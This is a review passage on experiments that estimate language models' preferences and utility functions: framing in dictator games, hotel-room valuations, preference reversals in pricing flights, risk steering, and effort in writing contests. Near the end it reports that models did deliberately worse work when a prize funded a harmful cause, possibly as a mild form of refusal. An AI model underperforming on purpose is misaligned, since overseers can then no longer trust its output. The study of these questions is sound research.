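Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) studied framing with a version of the dictator game in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve Board working paper. Player A offers Player B a share of a pot of money. If B accepts, they split the pot as offered, and if B rejects, A keeps all of it. A Player A who wants only money should therefore offer nothing. The researchers gave the game to ten open models and collected about 120 answers from each, varying the size of the pot and whether the prompt asked for a rationale.

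They described the game in three ways. In the adviser version, the model helps Player A choose an offer. In the first-person version, the user and the model divide the pot between them. In the third-person version, the prompt describes two players and tells the model that it is Player A. The table shows the estimated offers, as percentages of the pot, when the prompt did not ask for a rationale. It leaves out the size of the pot, which made no meaningful difference.

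| Model | Adviser | First person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.5 | 19.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.1 | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 43.7 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 5.7 | 29.2 | 51.2 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 43.6 | 48.5 | 48.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 50.9 | 54.0 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 44.9 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 36.1 | 44.3 |
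| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 34.2 | 46.6 |

The largest shifts involve the adviser version, but they can't be attributed to framing alone, because only that prompt includes a reminder that Player A wants as many points as possible. Llama 4 Scout moved from 1 to 46 per cent, possibly because it follows a client's stated goal and shares evenly when it isn't given one.

The gap between the first- and third-person versions is harder to explain away, although here the recipient changes from an anonymous player to the user. A tendency to please the user should lead a model to offer more in the first person. Maverick did, but both Mistral Small models offered much less.

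To turn the offers into utilities, Cook and colleagues used a formula based on the work of the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If Player A offers a share p of no more than half, its value to A is

v(p) = (1 − p) − α × (1 − 2p)

The first term is the share that A keeps. The second is a penalty, weighted by α, for keeping more than B gets. A separate weight applies to offers above one half. Raising the offer by one percentage point reduces A's share by one point but narrows the gap by two, so a chooser with α below 0.5 keeps everything and one with α above 0.5 splits the pot evenly.

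The paper gives its estimates as logarithms. Converted back, α is about 0.17 for Maverick. For the other eight models with an estimate, it ranges from 1.5 for Phi 4 to 3.7 for OLMo 2. Gemma 3 has no estimate because its offers never varied. Cook and colleagues cite a review of experiments on people that puts both weights between 0.4 and 0.5. They conclude that most of the models dislike inequality more than people typically do.

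However, no single α can explain the choices of Mistral Small 3.1. Offering 0.8 per cent as an adviser requires an α below 0.5, while offering 43.7 per cent as Player A requires an α above 0.5. An offer such as 16 per cent is also never the best choice under the formula, so the model's first-person average must come from noise or from a mixture of small and even offers.

Some offers may reflect a misreading of the rules instead of generosity. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40 per cent partly by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. That is a good reason in the better-known ultimatum game, where both players get nothing if B refuses, but in the game tested here, A keeps the whole pot if B refuses. Under the formula, such an offer counts as evidence that Phi 4 cares about equality.

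### Currency trades and rent

Cook and colleagues then disguised the game while keeping its payoffs. In one version, the user has Japanese yen to sell and can offer an acquaintance or a best friend a discount. If the other person declines, the user exchanges the yen elsewhere for the full amount, so the best discount for the user is again zero. In other versions, a landlord can reduce a tenant's rent, or a trader can offer an institutional buyer a discount on a currency position. The next table compares the adviser version of the original game with the discounts offered to an acquaintance and two rental prompts, again in percentages and without a rationale.

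| Model | Original game | Yen discount | Rent reduction, two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 and 12.4 |
| OLMo 2 | 53.3 | 38.5 | 21.6 and 5.9 |
| Phi 4 | 52.3 | 53.1 | 16.0 and 6.2 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 29.8 | 16.3 | 22.5 and 23.0 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 34.5 | 12.6 | 25.8 and 27.7 |

Most of the shifts are towards self-interest, even though these prompts don't mention the goal of getting as much money as possible. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in the yen and currency-trading versions. But Phi 4 offered the same discount on yen as in the original game, and Gemma 3 became more generous when the money was rent. Asking OLMo 2 for a rationale cut its yen discount from 38.5 to 17.4 per cent. Calling the buyer a best friend instead of an acquaintance had no clear effect on any of these models.

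The researchers attribute the shifts partly to the models' knowledge of economics. Models that recognised the dictator game often cited the literature on it, and the disguises seem to have made this less likely. If so, an even split in the original game may reflect a remembered result more than a preference. Another explanation is that the disguise changes what a fair person would do. Few people would think it unfair for a trader to refuse a bank a discount, and charging the market rent is less obviously selfish than keeping a windfall. In one of the two rental prompts, the user is a tenant asking how much of a reduction the landlord will offer, so the model isn't asked to make a choice.

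Framing had an equally large effect on patience. In another task from the same paper, the model receives unemployment benefit and decides whether to accept a job that pays a stated wage every day. If it declines, it gets a new offer the next day. The lowest wage it accepts implies a discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives one period later. A second prompt describes the same problem as the sale of an asset that pays a dividend. Mistral Small 3.1 was much more patient in the job version, with an estimated discount factor of about 0.64 compared with 0.18 in the asset version, while Phi 4 was much less patient in the job version, at 0.20 compared with 0.58.

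These discount factors are also implausible for human patience. Even at 0.8 a day, a dollar due in a week would be worth only 21 cents today. The estimation often failed as well. Mistral v0.3 accepted almost any wage, and most models sometimes accepted offers below the benefit they already received, which no degree of impatience can explain.

### What a model would pay for a hotel room

A model that books hotels has to weigh price against comfort for someone else. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night and differed in floor, view, minibar, cancellation terms, club access and whether they came with a smartphone. The models answered at temperature 0, and the researchers repeated the choices with the two rooms swapped.

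Willingness to pay is the price increase that exactly offsets a feature. The researchers fitted a logit model, then divided the weight on each feature by the weight on price, ignoring the sign. As with Buchanan and Foster's β, multiplying all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the ratio. The table shows the results for prompts with no information about the user, next to those from an earlier study of hotel guests.

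| Feature | Llama 3.3 (70B) | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | HK$511 | HK$116 | HK$264 | HK$771 |
| Each higher floor | HK$8 | HK$11 | HK$11 | HK$22 |
| Club access | HK$1,874 | HK$1,349 | HK$849 | HK$437 |
| Alcohol in the minibar | HK$325 | HK$304 | HK$165 | HK$226 |
| Smartphone | HK$1,287 | HK$377 | HK$128 | HK$164 |
| Free cancellation | HK$1,616 | HK$712 | HK$439 | HK$122 |

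All three models valued the club more than the guests did and the view less. Reusens and colleagues suspected that the club's long description was partly responsible. When they removed the words about breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, Llama's valuation fell from HK$1,874 to HK$864. They warn that hotels could exploit this by describing a feature at length. But those words also tell the model what the club includes, and some of it, such as breakfast, has value. To isolate the effect of length, a researcher could add the same number of words without any new information.

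Personas changed the valuations far more. One prompt described a user on a business trip whose company would pay for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. With this prompt, the estimated value of club access was HK$9,746 for Llama, HK$12,730 for GPT-4o and HK$92,562 for Gemini. These figures are absurd if read literally, since the prices of two rooms never differed by more than HK$1,600. They are so large because the valuation is calculated by dividing by the weight on price, which is close to zero when the prompt implies that price hardly matters.

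The other persona was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the data could not show how much it would pay for any feature. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room more than 95 per cent of the time, which left few choices for estimating the value of each feature. Both models appeared to prefer a city view to a harbour view, but this is more likely a product of the sparse data than a real preference.

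Examples of past choices had similar effects. After three examples in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose to between 6 and 10 times its original level. Combining these examples with the business persona changed the sign of Gemini's weight on price. The formula then implied a preference for higher prices and a negative monetary value for every feature. Because a tiny change in a price weight near zero can turn a large positive valuation into a large negative one, researchers should report the weight on price alongside the ratio.

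These shifts are evidence that the models used what they knew about the user, though not always sensibly. Giving GPT-4o one clear example of a cheap choice raised most of its valuations instead of lowering them. Reusens and colleagues also left out four smaller models because their answers showed no sensible trade-off even without a persona. The logit model explained little of their behaviour, they tended to take the first option, and some appeared to prefer higher prices.

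A model's choices can also vary too little with the persona for a researcher who wants to simulate different people. Cook and colleagues gave seven models descriptions of 60 fictional Americans and collected about 25,000 offers in the dictator game from each model. The persona explained about 65 per cent of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6 per cent for each of the other six models. Those six tended to favour equal splits and explain them in the character's voice. For example, Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant, justified an offer of 45 per cent by citing her professional values.

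### No utility function, or one for each context?

One interpretation of frame effects is that a model has no utility function over outcomes and its answers depend on the prompt as a whole. Another is that it has a separate utility function for each context, such as sharing a windfall or trading currency.

If a model has one utility function per context, estimates of that function should agree across paraphrases of the same frame, predict the model's choices between new options in that frame, and not depend on details irrelevant to the preference. If it has no utility function, the prompt's layout and length may affect its choices as much as the subject does, and an estimate from one prompt will be poor at predicting its choices under another.

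In the portfolio results, the answer depends on the model. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 (8B) kept nearly the same attitude to risk in all three wordings. For Llama 3.1 (8B), we would have to count an equals sign as a new context, and the idea would be useless for prediction if contexts were that narrow. Yet in each wording Llama's choices were almost perfectly transitive, and the quadratic formula explained 75 to 89 per cent of the variation in its logit gaps. Coherent answers to one prompt are therefore weak evidence of a utility function that applies to other prompts.

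In the dictator game, offers did not depend on the size of the pot, which Cook and colleagues take as a sign of consistent preferences. A utility function could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of answering "half". The job-search results give less support for consistent preferences. When the unemployment benefit rose by one standard deviation, Phi 4's estimated discount factor fell by 0.21, although the size of the benefit should not affect how much someone values the future. For nearly all the models, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 even within one frame.

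A better test would use several paraphrases of each frame. Suppose a model's indifference point for a gamble is close to $40 whenever a paraphrase describes it as an investment and close to $70 whenever one describes it as a game. A researcher could then predict the model's choices in a new paraphrase from its frame alone, which would support a utility function for each context. If the indifference points ranged from $20 to $90 within both frames, the frame would explain little. A mixture of rankings, such as Chawla and colleagues propose, could also produce frame effects if each frame changed how often the model used each ranking.

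People show frame effects too. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people chose a sure outcome over a gamble when the options were described in terms of lives saved, but chose the gamble when they were described in terms of deaths. Cook and colleagues based their disguises on the finding that people give less in dictator games when the recipient is more distant or anonymous. Economists don't usually conclude from such results that people have no preferences, so frame effects alone can't justify that conclusion about a language model. Changing the verb or the punctuation is different, because it gives the chooser no new reason to prefer either option.

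A person who sees both descriptions side by side can recognise that they describe the same choice and decide what she wants. A researcher could give a model the same chance by showing it the pot of money and the currency trade in one prompt, explaining that the payoffs are identical and asking for a single policy for both. If the model chose the same policy when the prompt was paraphrased and when the descriptions were reordered, that policy would be more likely to reflect its preference than either of its original answers. If the policy still followed whichever description came last, the explanation would have made no difference.

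## Whether different questions yield the same utilities

If one kind of question produces the same error every time, repeating the question, swapping its options or rewording it won't reveal the error. Researchers have to ask a different kind of question. Suppose a model overstates what a traveller would pay by 20 per cent whenever it prices a single flight. It would price two flights worth $300 and $240 to the traveller at $360 and $288. These estimates look stable because they are the same in every sample and paraphrase. But they imply that the better flight is worth $72 more, while the model might correctly estimate the difference at $60 if a researcher asked for it directly.

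Even then, some errors go undetected. If the model added $50 to its price for each flight, the difference between the prices would still be $60, and the answers to the two questions would agree.

### Preference reversals in people

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the best-known case of people failing this test. They asked people to choose between a bet with a high chance of a modest prize and a bet with a low chance of a large prize, and also to put a price on each. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one.

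For example, someone might choose a 90 per cent chance of $10 over a 20 per cent chance of $50, but ask at least $8 to sell the first bet and $12 to sell the second. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, and she would rather have $12 than $8, she chose the wrong bet. The opposite reversal was much rarer, so random error is a poor explanation. A common explanation is that people focus on the prizes when they name a price and on the chance of winning when they choose. Someone who answers this way could give the same two answers for years, even though they imply different utilities.

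### Two ways to price a flight

Ford and colleagues looked for similar contradictions in language models that estimate what a customer would pay. Each prompt describes the customer in a sentence or two, for example as someone whose main priority is a low fare. A single-item question describes a flight without its price and asks for the most the customer would pay. A comparison question describes two offers with their prices and asks how much to add to the second price to make the customer indifferent between them. A negative answer means the second offer would have to become cheaper.

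Suppose offer 1 is item x at price p and offer 2 is item y at price q. Let U(x) be what x is worth to the customer in dollars, compared with buying nothing. Ford and colleagues assume that money enters linearly, so an offer is worth U minus its price. The answer to a single-item question should then be U(x). If r is the answer to the comparison question,

U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p

r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]

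The comparison answer, r, should therefore equal the customer's surplus from offer 2 minus the surplus from offer 1. One check calculates both surpluses from the single-item answers and compares their difference with r. The other check uses only comparison questions. It compares offer 1 with a third offer, compares the third offer with offer 2, and adds the two answers. The sum should equal r because the third offer's surplus is added in the first answer and subtracted in the second.

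Suppose an eight-hour flight costs $200 and a five-hour flight costs $290. The model's single-item answers put the most the customer would pay at $240 for the slow flight and $300 for the fast one. The surpluses are $40 and $10, so the comparison answer, which is the fast flight's surplus minus the slow flight's, should be −$30. If it is +$20 instead, the two results differ by $50, or about 20 per cent of the average price of the two flights. The better deal also changes from the slow flight in the single-item answers to the fast one in the comparison.

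The path check adds a six-and-a-half-hour flight at $240. The model answers +$15 for the step from the slow flight to the added one and −$5 for the step from the added one to the fast flight. The two steps sum to $10 and the direct answer was $20, so the gap is $10.

Ford and colleagues average 15 answers to each question, so some of these gaps could be noise. If single answers have a standard deviation of $20, each average has a standard error of about $5.20. Each gap combines three averages, so its standard error is √3 times as large, or about $8.90, and a 95 per cent interval extends about $17.50 either way. The $50 gap would count as a disagreement and the $10 gap would not.

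### Results for six models

The study covered flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three customer descriptions for each. It used 300 questions, each in a fresh conversation, which gave 4,500 answers per model. For each combination of model, item type and customer, the researchers found the dollar values that best fit all the average answers. They measured the misfit as the square root of the average squared error. The table gives the misfit as a percentage of the average listed price, then the share of checks in which the gap was statistically distinguishable from zero.

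| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Path checks that disagree | Single-item checks that disagree | Single-item checks that reverse the preferred offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
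| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

For every model, the researchers rejected the claim of a single consistent utility function per customer. Five models gave inconsistent answers in all nine combinations of item type and customer, and Qwen gave demonstrably inconsistent answers in four.

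Qwen's better record probably reflects noisier answers. Its misfit for apartments was larger than that of Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.5, yet none of its three apartment tests was significant after correction for multiple tests. If noise alone produced this misfit, Qwen's single answers would have a standard deviation of about $370, on rents averaging about $2,300. With that much noise, averages of 15 answers can't reveal even fairly large contradictions, so counting significant disagreements makes a noisy model look more consistent than a precise one.

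For every model, results from the two kinds of question disagreed more often than results from the different paths did. With 95 per cent intervals, chance would produce disagreements in about 5 per cent of checks. That is close to Qwen's rate on the path check but far below every model's rate on the single-item check. In 2.1 to 12.5 per cent of the 48 single-item checks per model, answers to the two kinds of question also favoured different offers by more than the noise could explain. In those cases, software that books the better of two flights would make a different booking depending on how it had asked about the customer.

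Twelve of the 19 reversals across all models were between flights, six were between apartments and only one was between hotel rooms, although hotels had by far the largest misfit. This is probably because the hotel prices were far apart, at $100, $550 and $1,000 a night. A contradiction of $100 can't change which offer is preferred when one is $400 better. The hotel answers could therefore be accurate enough for choosing between two such rooms but much too inaccurate for setting a price.

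Part of the difference in misfit is statistical. The flight fit has 19 free values for 38 average answers, while the hotel fit has only three for 23, so the flight fit can fit more of the contradictions. If the contradictions were spread randomly over the questions, the flight misfit would be about 71 per cent of their typical size and the hotel misfit about 93 per cent. That would make the hotel misfit about 1.3 times as large as the flight misfit, but it was 4 to 9 times as large. The hotel questions may also have been stranger, since the rooms differed only in their star rating and the offers included a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

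Models generally did worse on the path check when the path had more steps. Ford and colleagues divided four changes in a single feature, such as a flight's duration, into smaller steps. With two steps, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the answers for each step ranged from 0.5 per cent of the price for Llama to 8.3 per cent for GPT-OSS. With 16 steps, it ranged from 10.5 to 36.2 per cent for the same two models. Rounding could produce this pattern. If a shorter journey is worth $80, each of 16 equal steps is worth $5, and a model that answers in multiples of $10 and always rounds the same way will give a total of $0 or $160. Four paths are too few to show how fast the error generally grows.

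### Possible explanations for the contradictions

The customer descriptions are vague. One customer "would pay somewhat more for a meaningfully shorter trip", with no amount specified. In one conversation the model might therefore imagine that the customer would pay $20 for each hour saved, and in the next conversation $60.

But this kind of variation can't cause the contradictions by itself, because the checks use average answers and the formula for r is linear in the utilities. If each imagined customer accounts for half the answers to every question, the average answers to both kinds of question will describe a customer who pays $40 an hour. A mixture of consistent utility functions, like the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose, would therefore pass both checks unless the question changed the proportions, for instance if high listed prices made the model imagine a richer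 customer.

The assumption about money is a more serious limitation, because a consistent customer can violate it. Suppose a student has only $300. She would pay at most $300 for either of two flights, so her single-item answers are the same. But if both flights cost $150, she would pay $40 extra for the faster one. The method would count this as a $40 contradiction, although the answers differ only because her budget capped the single-item answers. Ford and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes budget limits and the effect of wealth on what a dollar is worth.

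They also used only one wording for each kind of question. In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, changing the wording considerably altered some models' risk aversion, so the gap between single-item and comparison answers might be no larger than the gap between answers to two paraphrases of the same question. A researcher could test this by asking both kinds of question in several wordings. If answers were consistent across paraphrases but still differed between the two kinds of question, the difference would come from the method of measurement rather than the wording.

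The answers concern an imagined customer, so they provide little evidence about whether the models have consistent preferences of their own. The study also doesn't compare the models with people. Framing also affects what people say they would pay, so the models may be no less consistent than real customers. Ford and colleagues suggest asking people the same questions, which would also show whether the models' single-item or comparison answers are closer to what real customers say.

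### Stated prices and choices between gambles

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, came closer to Lichtenstein and Slovic's comparison. They had Google's Gemma 2 (9B) price gambles and choose between them, this time without a customer. Every gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities differed.

In the choice task, the model made 3,000 choices, each between two gambles. The chosen gamble stayed for the next round, and a random new one replaced the other. Gambles that the model likes survive longer, so the distribution of survivors measures its preferences. Zhu and colleagues assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the density of survivors around a gamble is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score. A gamble with twice the density of another should therefore beat it two times out of three.

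To get the prices, the researchers gave the model $100 in the prompt and asked for the most it would pay to play each gamble. The map of the choices differed sharply from the map of the prices and showed finer gradations.

But two such maps would look different even if the answers agreed perfectly. Suppose the model cares only about a gamble's average payoff, and its score rises by 1 for every $20. A gamble that pays $80 on average should then have twice the price of one that pays $40, but e², or about 7.4, times the density. Comparing the maps would at least require taking the logarithm of the density first. A more direct test would count how often the model chose the gamble it had priced higher, the comparison that revealed reversals in people.

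The price question also asks for something slightly different from a certainty equivalent, although Zhu and colleagues use that term. Someone who starts with $100 and whose utility is the logarithm of her wealth values an even chance of $0 or $100 as much as a sure $41.42. But she would pay at most $38.20 for the gamble, because paying leaves her poorer if she loses. A consistent chooser can therefore give slightly different answers to the two questions.

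The researchers mainly wanted to change the model's attitude to risk. They looked for a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the model's internal activity to make it take more risks. They used regression on the model's activity while it read about each gamble to predict how much it liked that gamble. They did this once with the results of the choices and once with the prices. The two vectors had a correlation of −0.63 in the model's first layer, 0.04 in layer 10, 0.48 in layer 25 and 0.64 in layer 41.

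A correlation of 0.64 suggests that prices and choices have something in common, but these figures are hard to interpret as agreement between preferences. The regression sets many weights to zero, and when several parts of the activity carry the same information, small differences in the data can change which parts it keeps. The effects on behaviour are easier to interpret. In four test choices, adding either vector moved the model towards the risky option and subtracting it moved the model towards the safe one. Prices and choices therefore both contain usable information about the model's attitude to risk, even if they imply different utilities.

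If a chooser maximizes expected utility, gambles it finds equally good lie on straight, parallel lines when plotted by their probabilities. Zhu and colleagues found that Gemma's choices did not form this pattern and did not fit the best-known psychological alternative either. If that is right, the choices alone don't give a cardinal scale for the three prizes, so there is no single set of utilities for the stated prices to match.

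### One utility function for fifteen tasks and three games

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares two larger sets of choices. For the first, the researchers gave Gemma 4 (31B), Muse Glimmer (30B) and Qwen 3.8 (27B) 15 economic tasks, most of them from published experiments on people. In some tasks, the model divides tokens between itself and a passive recipient. In others, it weighs tokens for itself against money for an environmental cause. For the second set, the same models played three games against a simple program whose rule was disclosed in the prompt.

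The researchers fitted the same form of utility function to the battery and to each game:

U = m × [(1 − a) × own tokens + a × other's tokens] − g × gap + v × environment

Here m is the weight on money, and a is the share of that weight placed on the other player's tokens. g is the weight on the gap between the two players' holdings, and v is the weight on the environment. The absolute values of m, g and v add up to 1. The fit also allows for random choices and, in the games, for poor planning.

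Without instructions about what to value, all three models had an a of roughly one half in the battery, meaning their choices gave the other person's tokens about as much weight as their own. In all three games, a was close to zero. The weight on the environment was also higher in the battery than in any of the games. Only the weight on the gap was similar in both settings, at close to zero.

These differences imply different behaviour. In one of the games, each player decides how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the player and 0.8 to the partner, and ignore the environment and the gap. For each token contributed, the player loses 0.4 tokens and the partner gains 0.8. If a is one half, each contributed token adds 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, to the weighted total of tokens, so the player should contribute everything.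 The same holds for any a above one third. Below one third, including at zero, each contribution lowers the total, so the player should contribute nothing.

The researchers therefore used the battery to predict choices in the final round of each game. The models have no later rounds to plan for at that point, so a failure to think ahead can't explain a wrong prediction. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the battery predicted. The gap was largest for Muse and Qwen in the contribution game.

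Telling the models what to value brought the estimates from the games and the battery closer together, but they still differed. When told to care only about money, the models gave it an average weight of 0.98 in the games and 0.63 in the battery. When told to care only about the environment, they gave it an average weight of 0.95 in the battery, but the average ranged from 0.42 to 0.99 in the games. Across 23 such sets of instructions, estimates from one game generally matched those from another better than the battery's estimates did, especially for money and the environment. Utilities fitted to one game also usually predicted choices in another at least as accurately as calculating the best play under the instructions did.

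This pattern fits the idea of a separate utility function for each context, with the three games as one context and the battery as another. But the games also share a format in which the model gets ten tokens a round, chooses a number from 0 to 10 and reads a numerical rule for the environmental effect. The study used only one description of each game, so it can't separate a shared preference from a shared response to the format.

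The outcomes in the battery and the games may also not be the same. In the battery, the environmental outcome is a payment to an environmental organisation or the retirement of European emission permits, while in the games it is an abstract score. The other person is a passive recipient in the battery, but in the games is a partner that follows a known, mechanical rule. A person could happily share with a stranger and feel no duty to share with a program. The results are therefore strong evidence against using the battery's weights to predict play in the games, but weaker evidence that the models contradict themselves.

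### Fitted utilities and effort

Zhou and Ackerman used a writing competition to compare fitted utilities with effort, rather than with answers to another question. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices, but the models wrote no better when a win would fund an outcome they preferred.

The favoured outcome won between 48.7 and 53.6 per cent of comparisons (95 per cent interval), so its average advantage is unlikely to exceed about 4 percentage points. Urging the models to do well gave an advantage of about 27 points. This urging reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and writing task, while the favoured outcome did not reliably improve it in any of them.

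Zhou and Ackerman tested several explanations for this. If the difference between the two rewards had been too small, larger differences should have had more effect, but each extra unit of utility changed the share of wins by only about 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.0. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference. Nor were the models already doing their best, because the exhortation had produced better essays than the plain prompt, and essays written for a favoured outcome were no better than those written under the plain prompt.

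The models did respond to what the prize would fund. When the prompt promised to fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of its comparisons with work they did when no cause was stated. This is weaker evidence that the models weigh outcomes in general, because they had probably been trained to refuse harmful requests, and poor work may be a milder form of refusal.

The utility scale alone does not predict how effort will vary with the outcome, so the null result does not by itself count against the scale. Suppose extra effort raises the chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent. If the favoured outcome is worth 3 more than no funding and the other outcome is worth 1 more, the effort adds 0.3 to expected utility for the first and 0.1 for the second. A chooser who maximizes expected utility would work harder for the favoured outcome than for the other only if the disutility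 of the effort lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Below that range it would work hard for both, and above it for neither.

This calculation needs two numbers that the fitted scale doesn't provide. The scale's zero is arbitrary, so it doesn't measure how much better an outcome is than no funding, and the choices don't show how much utility a model loses by exerting effort, if it loses any. The exhorted models wrote incident reports that were about 66 words longer and used rarer words, but they may have treated the exhortation as an instruction about what kind of text to write, which requires no motive. Still, the rewards covered a wide range of utilities, so the loss from effort could explain the null result only if it lay outside nearly all of that range.

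The failure is therefore evidence against using the fitted utilities to measure motivation, but not against using them to summarize choices between outcomes. The contradictions that Ford and colleagues found are more damaging to a utility scale. Both of their questions are about the same dollar values, so one utility function has to predict both answers unless the assumption about money is wrong.

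Zhou and Ackerman also conclude that preferences that look misaligned in such choices are not necessarily a safety concern. This is true of preferences' effect on effort, but a preference can matter without making a model work harder. They cite a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model that advises a donor affects the outcome through what it recommends, regardless of how much effort it puts into the explanation.

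A fairer test of the scale would keep the writing competition but let the model choose between two contests with different outcomes as prizes. If it chose the contest whose prize had the higher fitted utility, the scale would have predicted a choice in a new setting. The researcher could then make that contest's task longer or less appealing until the model switched to the other. The switch point would show how much work the model will accept for a preferred outcome, even if the quality of the work never changes.
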